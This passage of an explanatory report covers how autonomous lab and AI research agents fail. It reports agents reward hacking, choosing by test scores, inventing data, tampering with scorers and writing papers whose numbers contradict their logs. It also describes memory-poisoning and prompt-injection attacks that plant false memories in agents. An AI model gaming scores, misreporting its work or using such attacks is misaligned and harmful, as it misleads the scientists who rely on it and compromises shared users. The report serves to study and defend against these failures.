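Losing two points of yield is a minor problem. But suppose the reaction is safe only up to 75 °C and nobody has set that limit in the robot's software. The agent then overheats the flask by five degrees because the yield reading is wrong, even though the thermometer works perfectly. A smaller error would also be enough. If the error in the yield reading is $k\,(T-70)$, the apparent optimum is at $70 + 25k$, so any $k$ above 0.2 takes the agent past the limit. With $k = 0.2$, the reading at 75 °C is only one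 point too high.

Repeating the run on the same sensor does not reveal this error. Suppose each reading also varies at random, with a standard deviation of two points. The average of $n$ readings at 80 °C then has a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{n}$ points, but it is centered on 82 rather than 78. After 100 repeats, the agent would be very confident that the yield is close to 82%.

A second instrument whose errors don't depend on temperature would read about 78% at 80 °C, four points below the first. The two agree at 70 °C, so a comparison only at that temperature would miss the error. Comparing them at both temperatures is safer, because the gap between them will change by four points even if the second instrument has a constant error of its own.

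The second instrument also has to be unaffected by whatever caused the first one's error. If evaporation is the cause, any instrument that measures the concentration of the same sample will read too high. Weighing the purified dye would avoid that problem.

### Four ways for feedback to fail

| Fault | What it could look like in the dye run | Would repeating the run on the same instrument reveal it? |
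|---|---|---|
| Missing feedback | The instrument stops reporting and the software supplies its last value | Perhaps, if someone notices that the value never changes |
| Noisy or drifting feedback | The lamp in the instrument ages or flickers | Noise, yes; drift, only after enough time has passed |
| Correct feedback, misread | The agent takes a by-product's signal for the dye's | Probably not, because the agent is likely to misread it again |
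| Forged feedback | Someone alters the file of yields | Not if they alter the new reading in the same way |

(The yield is also the agent's score, and an agent that learns to raise the score without making more dye is a different problem.)

Some feedback is missing because nobody measures it. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, know what goes into the furnace and what comes out, but not which reactions happen in between. They are installing a furnace system that will monitor the synthesis as it happens.

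A missing reading is more dangerous when it looks like a real measurement than when the gap is obvious. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, propose that the software flag every missing, out-of-date or interpolated reading. When readings are out of date, the system would stop acting and only observe, or ask a person to confirm. Their design also records the calibration and timing of each step, so that people can later tell a bad decision by the model from a device failure. Most of the design is still a proposal, and they have not yet completed systematic safety tests on hardware.

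Drift is easy to see in Claude-Light, a small teaching instrument that students operate over the internet. (The name is unrelated to Anthropic's model.) Kitchin (2025) describes the instrument in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs in the Development of Self-Driving Laboratories*. It shines coloured light on a sensor that is open to the room, so daylight and office lamps affect the readings and at some times of day push some colour channels to their maximum.

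In a loop, drift over time can turn into an error that depends on temperature. Suppose the dye instrument's readings rise by four points an hour while the agent, starting at 70 °C, raises the temperature by ten degrees an hour. The error then grows by 0.4 points per degree, as in the worked example. Going back to 70 °C at the end of the day would reveal the drift, because the reading would be higher than in the morning. Trying the temperatures in random order would also help, but an agent that chooses each run based on the last one doesn't do this.

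Kitchin also shows that the model guiding a loop can understate its uncertainty. He fitted a statistical model to a few measurements and used it to find settings that should give a reading of 10,000 on each of three colour channels. The model's estimated uncertainty for red was about 84 units. In ten trials of those settings, the red readings averaged about 10,430, which is about 430 units too high and roughly five times the estimated uncertainty. Kitchin warns that a search using such a model can appear finished at an answer that isn't the best one.

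### The A-Lab's new materials

The best-known dispute about an autonomous laboratory is over how to interpret correct readings. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* describes a laboratory in which robots mixed powders, heated them and measured the product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so the pattern of peaks helps identify it. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of candidate materials. Another program then adjusted a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern matched the measured one, a procedure called Rietveld refinement.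 If the target material made up half of the product or less, an algorithm chose a new recipe.

Only part of the A-Lab relied on language models. Models trained on published syntheses helped to propose the first recipes, but other software read the patterns and chose the later experiments. This division of work is common. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun point out in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* that the language model in an autonomous laboratory may be just one component among optimisers, robot controllers and sensors. The A-Lab is therefore evidence about closed loops, and only indirectly about language models.

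The A-Lab's software used each interpretation to decide what to do next. It stopped searching once it measured a yield above 50%, so if it overstated every yield by five points, it would stop at a true yield of 46%. The A-Lab also kept a database of the 88 reactions it had observed between pairs of materials, and skipped recipes whose outcome it could already infer from the database, which could cut the number of recipes to consider by up to 80%. But if the software misidentified a material and stored the mistake, it could skip the test that would have exposed it. The dispute was about the final products, not about this effect.

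In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the original paper had classed as full successes.

| Problem | Syntheses affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The fitted model matched the measured pattern very poorly | 18 |
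| The fitted structure was not the one predicted | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Someone had already reported the compound | 3 |

The most common problem concerns disorder, which occurs in many crystals when two metals share the same set of positions at random. Databases of predicted materials usually give each metal its own positions, because random arrangements are hard to compute. The A-Lab was looking for these ordered materials, and Leeman and colleagues argue that about two thirds of its successes were probably disordered versions that chemists already knew.

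Diffraction can sometimes distinguish a predicted material from a known one. The predicted form of one magnesium–nickel oxide should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees, and the measured pattern didn't have one. But for a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the calculated patterns of the predicted and known materials are almost identical, so scanning the sample again would give the same ambiguous pattern.

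Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they don't claim their own fits are definitive. Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, had already answered the first criticisms in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided further data that he said confirmed the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

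The authors corrected the paper in January 2026, according to Helix, a science publication at Northwestern University. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say that by "novel" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that was in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes out of 57 targets. After reanalysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the 40 and judged the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. Reviewers checked this reanalysis. (These are not the same 36 that Leeman and colleagues examined, which included two syntheses that needed human help.)

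The corrected paper concedes much of the argument about novelty by acknowledging earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets. It also counts a synthesis as successful if the product is a partly disordered version of the target, so the 36 confirmed successes don't show that the A-Lab made the ordered materials it had predicted. The two sides still give very different accounts of whether the software identified the main material correctly. The hand analysis supports the A-Lab, but it checked the interpretation of the original diffraction patterns without adding new measurements.

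Language models now do this kind of interpretation too. *AutoXRD* (2026) describes language-model agents that analyse powder diffraction patterns, and warns that unverified conclusions can affect later experiments. It offers the system as support for expert review, not a replacement. *Dara* (2025) presents software that considers several possible explanations of a pattern, which should make an ambiguous result easier to recognise.

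### Agents that receive false tool results

Two 2026 experiments gave language-model agents faulty tool results, though in ordinary software tasks. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models on 24 tasks, such as handling files, trading shares and booking travel. In most runs, one tool call returned either an error message or a plausible but false result, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

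| What the tool returned | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A normal result | 26.8% |

The agents often reported problems when Kraishan had introduced none, so the 58.8% overstates how well they recognised false values. If they would have complained about 26.8% of results anyway, the share they caught because the value was wrong is about

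$$\frac{0.588 - 0.268}{1 - 0.268} \approx 0.44.$$

These were also large errors. The reading at 80 °C in the dye example is only about 5% too high.

An instruction to check each result did not improve detection. Kraishan cites an earlier experiment with a deliberately faulty calculator in which a short warning helped, so the effect of prompting may depend on the task.

In Kraishan's study, a single wrong value did not clearly change how the tasks ended. Even without faults, two runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, and the effect of a wrong value was within that variation. But the faults happened once and later calls worked normally, whereas a biased sensor is wrong every time.

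Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested four agents on 30 tasks with files, databases and web services, using faults that often persisted. In 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents answered correctly 45.6% of the time. In 37.1% of these runs they said that the data were unavailable or gave no answer, and in 17.3% they presented a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

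Runs ended in a false answer more often when a tool returned only part of the data (38.3%) than when it refused access to a file (15.3%). In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported $32,000 as the total for the whole table. The correct total was $48,750. DeepSeek-V4, which gave the fewest false answers overall (5.5%), still gave them in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

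In 91% of the runs with partial or corrupted data, the agent repeated the faulty call no more than once. Repeating it would have returned the same bad data, much as another run on the biased dye sensor would. Each task had another way to reach the right answer, but an agent that doesn't suspect the data is wrong has little reason to look for it.

It isn't clear whether more deliberation helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that false answers became 8.3 percentage points more common when agents could not reason step by step. Kraishan found that reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than similar models without that feature. Both results could be right, because Kaynar and colleagues measured false final answers, while Kraishan measured the agent's immediate reaction.

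Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor that combined a stronger model with ordinary code. It checked whether the values in an answer appeared in the tools' output and recalculated totals from the rows the agent had retrieved. With the monitor, correct answers rose to 56.3% and false ones fell to 10.8%. The monitor is useful for catching invented numbers, but it relies on the same tool output as the agent, so it would accept a wrong yield of 82% that came from the sensor.

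Neither study used laboratory instruments, so the idea that someone could steer a scientific agent by forging sensor readings is an inference from these results and the arithmetic of the loop. Radanliev, Santos and Maple (2026), in *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, likewise argue that a fault in what an agent perceives can pass into its decisions and then its actions. They describe that part of their work as conceptual, and in their experiments they attacked image classifiers.

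The inference is plausible because a forger would not need to touch the sensor. In the dye run, the analysis script from step 3 runs under the chemist's login and may be able to edit the file where the instrument saves its yields. The forger could choose an error that disappears at 70 °C, where the chemist is most likely to check the instrument, while an accidental error would disappear there only by luck. The A-Lab had some protection against outsiders because only its control computer was connected to the internet.

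### Measuring in a different way

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future autonomous campaigns use independent tests that work on a different principle, and count attempted, reported and confirmed syntheses separately. Szymanski and colleagues themselves suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to diffraction.

A different instrument doesn't always measure the same thing. Leeman and colleagues note that tests of chemical composition usually give an average over the whole sample. If the sample is a mixture, as many of the A-Lab's products were, the average may not describe the target material. The chemist might have to purify the product first, which is difficult with solids and slows the loop.

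Measuring everything twice would also be expensive, so the chemist could reserve the second instrument for the agent's best result and one or two runs under quite different conditions. In the dye example, measurements at 70 °C and 80 °C would reveal the error if the instruments were precise. With random variation of two points in each reading, a single pair of readings at 80 °C could easily hide a four-point gap, so the chemist would need several from each instrument. The best time for this check is before the agent moves to hotter or otherwise riskier conditions, because afterwards the flask may already have overheated.

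The second reading also has to reach the chemist by a separate route to protect against forgery. If both instruments save their results to the same computer, someone who can edit one file can probably edit the other. A chemist who weighs the purified dye and reads the balance in person does not depend on either file.

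## Agents that pursue the score instead of the finding

The chemist wants to know how to make more dye, but the agent works from a measured yield. If the instrument is accurate, a higher measured yield usually means more dye. But even without an attacker or a faulty sensor, an agent that can run code, choose its data and repeat experiments can raise the measured yield without making more dye, for example by leaving failed reactions out of the average.

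Write $q$ for how good a result really is and $g$ for everything else that affects its score:

$$s = q + g.$$

The agent sees only the score $s$. It can increase $g$ by trying many things and keeping the highest-scoring one, which will tend to have a large $g$ by chance. It can also change $g$ directly, by replacing the test data or editing the program that calculates the score. A bare model can invent a result, but it gets no score back and can't try again.

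### Learned in training or within one task

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A model can learn to do this in training. Developers often have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts with a program, and strengthen whatever behaviour scored well. If a coding task counts as solved when the software passes its tests, a model that edits the tests gets full marks. The model then keeps this tendency in every later task.

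Reward hacking can also arise within a single task, in a model whose training is finished. In 2024, Pan and colleagues called this in-context reward hacking. Each score enters the agent's context, so the agent can see which changes raised the score and make more of them. One of their examples was an agent that writes social media posts, sees how much engagement they get and makes the next ones more controversial. Clearing the context removes what the agent learned this way, unless the agent saved notes, whereas a habit from training stays until someone retrains the model.

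An honest error can move a result in either direction. If the dye agent loses a tenth of its reactions by accident, the average yield may rise or fall, but if it drops them after seeing their yields, the average will probably rise. Pursuing the score can also determine which honest errors remain, because an agent that looks for bugs only after a disappointing result will fix the errors that lower its score and keep the ones that raise it.

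Reward hacking also differs from fraud by a user, in which the user wants a false result and asks the agent to help produce it. In reward hacking, the chemist has asked an honest question, and the agent produces a flattering answer without being asked to.

### The best of twenty

Suppose the dye agent tests 20 additives, none of which has any effect. It compares each additive with its own control runs, using a 5% test, which reports an effect one time in twenty when there is none. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one additive passes is

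$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If an agent tests five additives that have no effect, each independently at the 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to work is 23%. With a hundred additives, it is over 99%. A report that describes only the winning additive will look like a sound experiment.

Selection also inflates the size of a result. If yields vary at random with a standard deviation of two points, the highest yield from 20 identical runs will be about 3.7 points too high on average.

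Scientists call this p-hacking when people do it. A chemist could require each additive to pass a test at the 0.25% level, which brings the overall chance of a false winner back to about 5%, but setting that threshold requires knowing that the agent tried 20 additives. Repeating the winning comparison on fresh samples works even without knowing the number. A useless additive would win and then pass again only about 3% of the time ($0.64 \times 0.05$).

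*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. Their transcripts showed that they knew they were doing this. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluation removed the selection its rules did not allow.

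### Four tests of two AI scientists

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four kinds of bad practice in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. (A different group, also led by a Luo, ran the test with invented products described in an earlier section.) Both systems take a research task and produce code, experiments and a finished paper. Here, the task was to develop a program that sorts strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles". The researchers made up the task so that the models could not have seen it in training.

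**Benchmark choice.** Each system had to choose four datasets from a list of 20, which had meaningless names and ranged from very easy to very hard. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. When AI Scientist v2 saw only the names, it chose roughly evenly across five difficulty levels, with 18.0% of its choices from the easiest. When the list also gave the best previous accuracy on each dataset, which was higher for easier ones, that share rose to 47.1%. Choosing easier datasets would not necessarily have made the system look better, since a high previous score is harder to beat.

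**Data leakage.** Machine-learning researchers fit a program to training data and judge it on separate test data. Here, the researchers randomly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so even a program that applied the hidden rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels.

Neither system looked at the test data in any of its 20 runs. But AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four runs, and the researchers found that it had used only part of the supplied data or generated its own. Agent Laboratory did each of these once, and neither resulting paper disclosed it. AI Scientist v2's papers also sometimes left this out.

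According to its log, Agent Laboratory invented the dataset to speed up training or prototyping. The run scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the shortcut saved time without producing an impressive result. Shah also told *Science* that the systems filled in data lost when one module handed work to another, according to 科技导报's Chinese translation of the magazine's report. That seems more like a bad attempt to repair missing data than an attempt to raise a score, though either would mislead a reader of the paper.

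To test for metric misuse, the researchers gave the systems two measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many different colours. They mislabelled test examples so that one measure came out lower than the other. A system trying to make its results look good would report only the higher one.

Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order in which the prompt listed the measures. When the shape measure came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When the colour measure came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the higher one, but three runs are too few to show a preference. AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others instead, including some it had invented. Luo and colleagues found no evidence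 of deliberate misuse in either system.

**Selective reporting.** Both systems have a scoring step that picks the most promising experiment to develop or write up. The researchers assembled sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training data, the validation data (used for tuning) and the test data. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else.

| Experiment the system chose | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
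|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. Good practice is to choose an experiment using the validation data and look at the test data once, at the end. A system that did this would have made roughly the same choices in both conditions. These systems choose partly by test scores, so the best-of-twenty problem is built into their software.

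However, the reversed sets were odd, because an experiment that does badly in training and well on the test often has a bug. The 49% shows how heavily the scoring step weighs test results, not how often an ordinary project goes wrong. The study also covers only two systems from 2025 and one artificial task.

### The developers' replies, and what a reader can see

Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, said the study's "core findings are worth taking seriously", according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. He added that such systems come with plenty of disclaimers about the need for human oversight at every stage. Jeff Clune, a co-developer of AI Scientist, said his team does not advise publishing the system's output as it stands. The system also watermarks its papers to show their origin, according to the translated *Science* report.

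These replies are reasonable advice to users, but they don't address the design of a scoring step that has access to test results. Oversight also depends on what the person looks at. Luo and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for each problem in 200 research projects, half of which had it. They gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the complete logs and code.

| Problem | Correct verdicts from the paper alone | Correct verdicts with logs and code |
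|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selective reporting | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the papers were almost useless for this purpose. The improvement with logs is large, but it may be overstated for data leakage and metric misuse. These were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand, and for leakage they edited the logs to match.

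The checker also raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects while catching 78% of the faulty ones. If one paper in ten had a problem, then out of 1,000 papers it would flag 78 of the 100 faulty ones and 270 of the 900 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of the flagged papers would be faulty. The flags could still help a journal decide which papers to examine closely, but they would be a poor basis for rejecting them. Schmidgall agrees with Shah that journals can no longer rely on the paper alone.

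### Newer agents

Much stronger agents still write papers that don't match their work. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists for unpublished follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents attempted all of them, with no time limit. The agents knew the success conditions from the start, including that every number in their papers had to match a log entry. Of the 135 papers they wrote, 114 failed the integrity check. The agents commonly claimed work they had never done or reported numbers that contradicted their own records.

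The 21 passes came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra with 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol with six and Claude Opus 5.5 with four. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and it failed any paper that missed a single criterion. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many of those papers, so the 114 is a rough figure.

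The failures also rarely look like overt cheating. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the original judgements and found that the criteria for overt cheating, such as writing a result directly into the code or using test data in training, almost never flagged anything. They then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A number from the wrong run could be a slip or a way to report a better run, and finding it in the files does not show which.

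### Whoever sets the score

Anyone who controls the score can steer an agent that follows it. When researchers reversed the test scores but left the plans, code and training results unchanged, AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst experiment to choosing it about half the time. They were measuring bias, not mounting an attack, so it is an inference that an outsider could do the same. But an outsider who could edit the results file would have the same influence over the scoring step. The order of a list and a column of previous scores also changed what the systems did, and these often come from someone else's website.

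In the dye run, the script from another group calculates the yield. Suppose its author made it add two points whenever the solvent comes from a certain supplier. If the true yields are 80% in ethanol and 79% in the supplier's solvent, the agent sees 81% for the supplier's solvent and chooses it. The agent then looks for better conditions in that solvent, and the script adds the two points again in every comparison with ethanol. Like this script, the falsified datasets that Gyevnár and colleagues tested contained no instructions to the agent, but an altered score can keep influencing which experiments the agent runs after it has stopped using published data.

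An agent can also interfere with its own scorer. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite 2026 research in which agents tampered with evaluation code or leaked held-out data when they had the opportunity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the agents in the Hugging Face incident seemed to be acting mainly to learn how their evaluation's scorer worked. A laboratory can run the scoring program under an account that the agent cannot change and return only the result to the agent. This protects the program from tampering by the agent, but the agent remains vulnerable to whoever wrote the program.

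### Held-out tests

A held-out test uses data that played no part in developing the result. It is a good check on results that scored well by luck, if the agent uses it only once. If the agent sees its held-out score after each of 20 attempts and keeps the best, the chance of at least one false positive is again 64%.

Someone other than the agent has to keep the held-out data and run the final test, because telling the agent that the data are held out is not enough. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the agents were told in their prompts that the test labels were withheld, yet test results still reached the scoring step. An agent that runs its own final test can also bypass the held-out data, as AI Scientist v2 did when it evaluated its program on data it had generated.

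Even a properly held-out test can't reveal a fault that affects both sets of data. The supplier's two-point bonus or a biased sensor's error would also appear in the fresh samples.

### Analyses fixed in advance

The chemist could write down beforehand which additives the agent will test, how many runs each will get and which statistical test it will use. If the agent then reported on only one additive, it would be obvious that the other 19 were missing. The plan would also expose a change of metrics, such as when AI Scientist v2 dropped both measures it had been given.

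But an agent may not follow its plan, just as the agents in *Into the Unknown* broke conditions they had received at the start. The plan's timing is also harder to trust with an agent than with a person. An agent with access to the data could run all 20 comparisons in minutes and then write a plan to test the one with the best result, so the chemist should store the plan before the data exist.

Strict plans also prevent an agent from following the unexpected leads that make it useful. A practical compromise is to let the agent explore freely, treat its findings as suggestions, and require a strict plan only when repeating the experiment on fresh samples. This takes extra laboratory time and doesn't settle whether yield was the right thing to measure.

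### Complete logs

Logs can show the other 19 experiments, but often nobody outside the project can read them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the execution records or the random seeds (the starting values for random steps) that a reader needs to reproduce a run.

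In tests by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, a check that simply searched the log for each number in the paper accepted between 87% and 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong place, because those numbers were in the files too. Their own program also checks whether the words around a number point to the right result. Human readers agreed that 78 of the 85 numbers it certified were traceable. But it certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a missing certificate is not evidence of misconduct.

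Recording the source of each number during the work should make this easier. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a study, co-led by Schmidgall, in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the study's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication.

A log misses whatever the agent did outside the recorded environment. An agent that can edit the log can remove its failures, so separate software should write it. An agent can also report selectively even when it links each number to the correct source. The ledger might show that the dye agent's reported yield came from run 14, but the chemist would have to look up the other runs to learn that it was the best of 20.

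## How a fault lasts in memory and spreads between agents

The dye agent's log is mainly for people to check, but in later sessions the agent itself reads the notes it saved in step 6.

A research campaign needs such notes because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and weeks of searches, scripts and yields won't fit. So the agent writes its goals, results and lessons to files or a database and reloads the relevant ones later. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives two scientific examples. EvoScientist keeps one memory for ideas and another for experiments, and records directions that failed as well as those that looked feasible. DeepScientist lets a finding guide later work only after it has passed a more demanding test.

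### One false note

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe memory as two operations. Write $B_k$ for the store after session $k$, $\tau_k$ for the record of everything that happened in that session, and $u_{k+1}$ for the user's next request. Then

$$B_k = U(B_{k-1}, \tau_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = \rho(B_k, u_{k+1}).$$

$U$ turns a session into notes, for example by extracting facts or merging summaries. $\rho$ then selects the notes that seem relevant to the next request. The selected notes are the $m$ in the agent's starting context.

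Suppose the dye agent's first session includes downloading a falsified dataset in which butanol performs badly, and the agent saves the note "Butanol gives poor yields, no need to test it". In the second session, the agent sees the note but not the dataset, its misleading README or its uploader's name. It tests ethanol and propanol and saves those results too. These results don't contradict the note, because the agent never tried butanol, just as it may never return to a temperature that gave a falsely low reading.

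A bare model has no store. When the conversation ends, the false file has no further effect, and an attacker has to reach the user all over again. (Chat products that keep notes about their users share the agent's weakness.)

Notes can also go wrong without an attacker. Ding and colleagues point out that an agent can retrieve a stored result with full confidence after a journal has retracted it, and that merging notes can strip the hedges from a finding. For example, "poor yields in one dataset" becomes "poor yields".

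### Writing to the store directly

The early experiments assumed an attacker who could add entries to the store. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) studied agents that convert each request and stored entry into a list of numbers and retrieve the entries whose numbers are closest to the request's. They searched for a short trigger phrase that would place any request containing it far from the other entries and close to the poisoned ones, so that the agent retrieves the poisoned ones. Without the phrase, the agent works almost normally.

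The attack poisoned 20 of about 23,000 entries for a driving agent, 4 of 10,000 for a question-answering agent and 2 of 700 for a health-records agent. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3. On average, they retrieved only poisoned entries in 81.2% of tests, and the attack reached its final goal, such as causing a collision, in 62.6%. The abstract reports a success rate of over 80%, which matches only the retrieval figure.

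Even the 62.6% may include some ordinary failures. In one question-answering test, a weaker attack scored 44.4% on its final goal, although the agent retrieved only poisoned entries in 2.8% of cases.

To use this attack on the dye agent, an attacker would have to both write to the chemist's store and get the trigger phrase into the chemist's request. Later attacks need much less access.

### Having the agent write the entry

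*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who has only an ordinary user's access to an agent whose users share one memory. The attacker asks normal-looking questions with a false claim attached, such as that one patient's data are now under another patient's number. The agent reasons from the claim and saves its reasoning as an example for later. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the claim, until the saved example looks like an ordinary question with wrong reasoning. In tests on shopping, health records and exam questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of attempts to save a false record succeeded, and the attack misled the agent on 76.8% of the victims' questions. If a research group shares one agent, someone who steals any member's account could attack it in the same way.

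An attacker may not need an account to plant a false memory. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents that a user asks an assistant to read. The text induces the assistant to save a false memory about the user, which can influence a conversation weeks later. They used 700 combinations of document and false memory and tested six models from 2026. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including scientific articles.

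When models managed their own memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved false preferences and beliefs in 64.2% of tests, and the other five models did so in 88.6% to 99.8%. Sonnet saved false memories meant to cause an action, such as uploading files, in 6.5% of tests, while the other five saved them in 67.0% to 97.0%. The software retrieved a planted memory for at least 90% of later requests on a related subject and for at most 18% of unrelated ones. Once a memory meant to cause an action was in the context of a related task, the models acted on it in 60% to 89% of tests.

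In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues added one hostile passage to one tool result in the first session, then let a GPT-5.6 Luna agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and chat tasks. The share of runs in which a simple passage took effect in a later session varied from 14.5% to 45.7% between memory systems. The table gives the results for passages that another model had refined for each system.

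| Memory system | What it stores | Runs in which the attack worked in the first session | Runs in which it worked in a later session |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 19.4% | 71.0% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 24.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core always in context | 25.8% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 9.7% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 4.3% | 30.1% |

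In every system, the attack was more likely to work after the session in which the agent read the passage than during it. So if a chemist watches the agent closely while it reads a suspicious page and sees nothing odd, that is weaker evidence that the page is safe than it seems.

A fuller memory offers some protection, because the hostile note has to compete with harmless ones. In runs that began with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, a refined passage never took effect later in Letta, but it still did in 45% of runs with Memora. A long research campaign needs an agent that writes to memory and retrieves from it a lot, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that agents designed to do both more aggressively are easier to exploit.

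The success rates above come mostly from everyday tasks. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) include code and science as one of three domains in *MemSecBench*, though their main results pool all three. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.5. False content stayed in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% it caused the planned harm in a later task.

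### Measurements filed under the wrong sample

*MemForm* (2026) distinguishes attacks that set the content of a memory entry from attacks that supply false evidence, which the agent then uses to form the entry itself. Ordinary clerical errors in a laboratory can also supply false evidence. *False-science induction in autonomous scientific discovery* (Liang and Liu, 2026) tested one such error on scientific data, but statistical models, rather than a language model, chose the experiments.

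The error is a swap, in which two real measurements end up attached to each other's samples. Every value in the archive is still genuine and the overall distribution is unchanged, so a check for odd values finds nothing. But if $m$ of a group's $n$ samples swap values with samples from a better group, and the values they gain are higher by $\Delta$ on average, the group's recorded average rises by

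$$\delta = \frac{m}{n}\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the dye archive holds 40 butanol reactions, and a sorting mistake swaps ten of their yields with ethanol yields that are 28 percentage points higher. Butanol's recorded average rises by seven points.

In the protein test, the program chose 500 of 45,520 variants over five rounds. A random selection would have included about 2.7 from one group of poor variants. The program picked an average of 47.1 from this group after 25 swaps that all favoured it, and 0.1 after 25 random swaps. In the materials test, with 250 choices, the corresponding figures were 15.0 and 0.0. So the number of errors mattered much less than whether they all favoured the same group, as they would if someone shifted a block of rows in a spreadsheet. New measurements eventually corrected the program, but only after it had used some of its choices on poor candidates.

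Liang and Liu also tested an alarm that stops any batch containing suspiciously many candidates from one group. When the operator had named the group to watch, the alarm stopped nearly all the misdirected protein choices. Without a named group, it stopped 66.5% of them and also went off in clean runs, because a good search also concentrates on promising groups. An agent that remembers its results in a table could make the same mistake, but Liang and Liu did not test one in this experiment.

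### Skills that the agent teaches itself

Some agents save procedures as well as facts. After solving a task, a *self-improving* agent stores the method as a reusable "skill", often a piece of code, and consults existing skills when it writes new ones. A bad skill can affect more of the agent's work than a false fact that misleads a decision, because the agent may run the skill on every dataset it handles.

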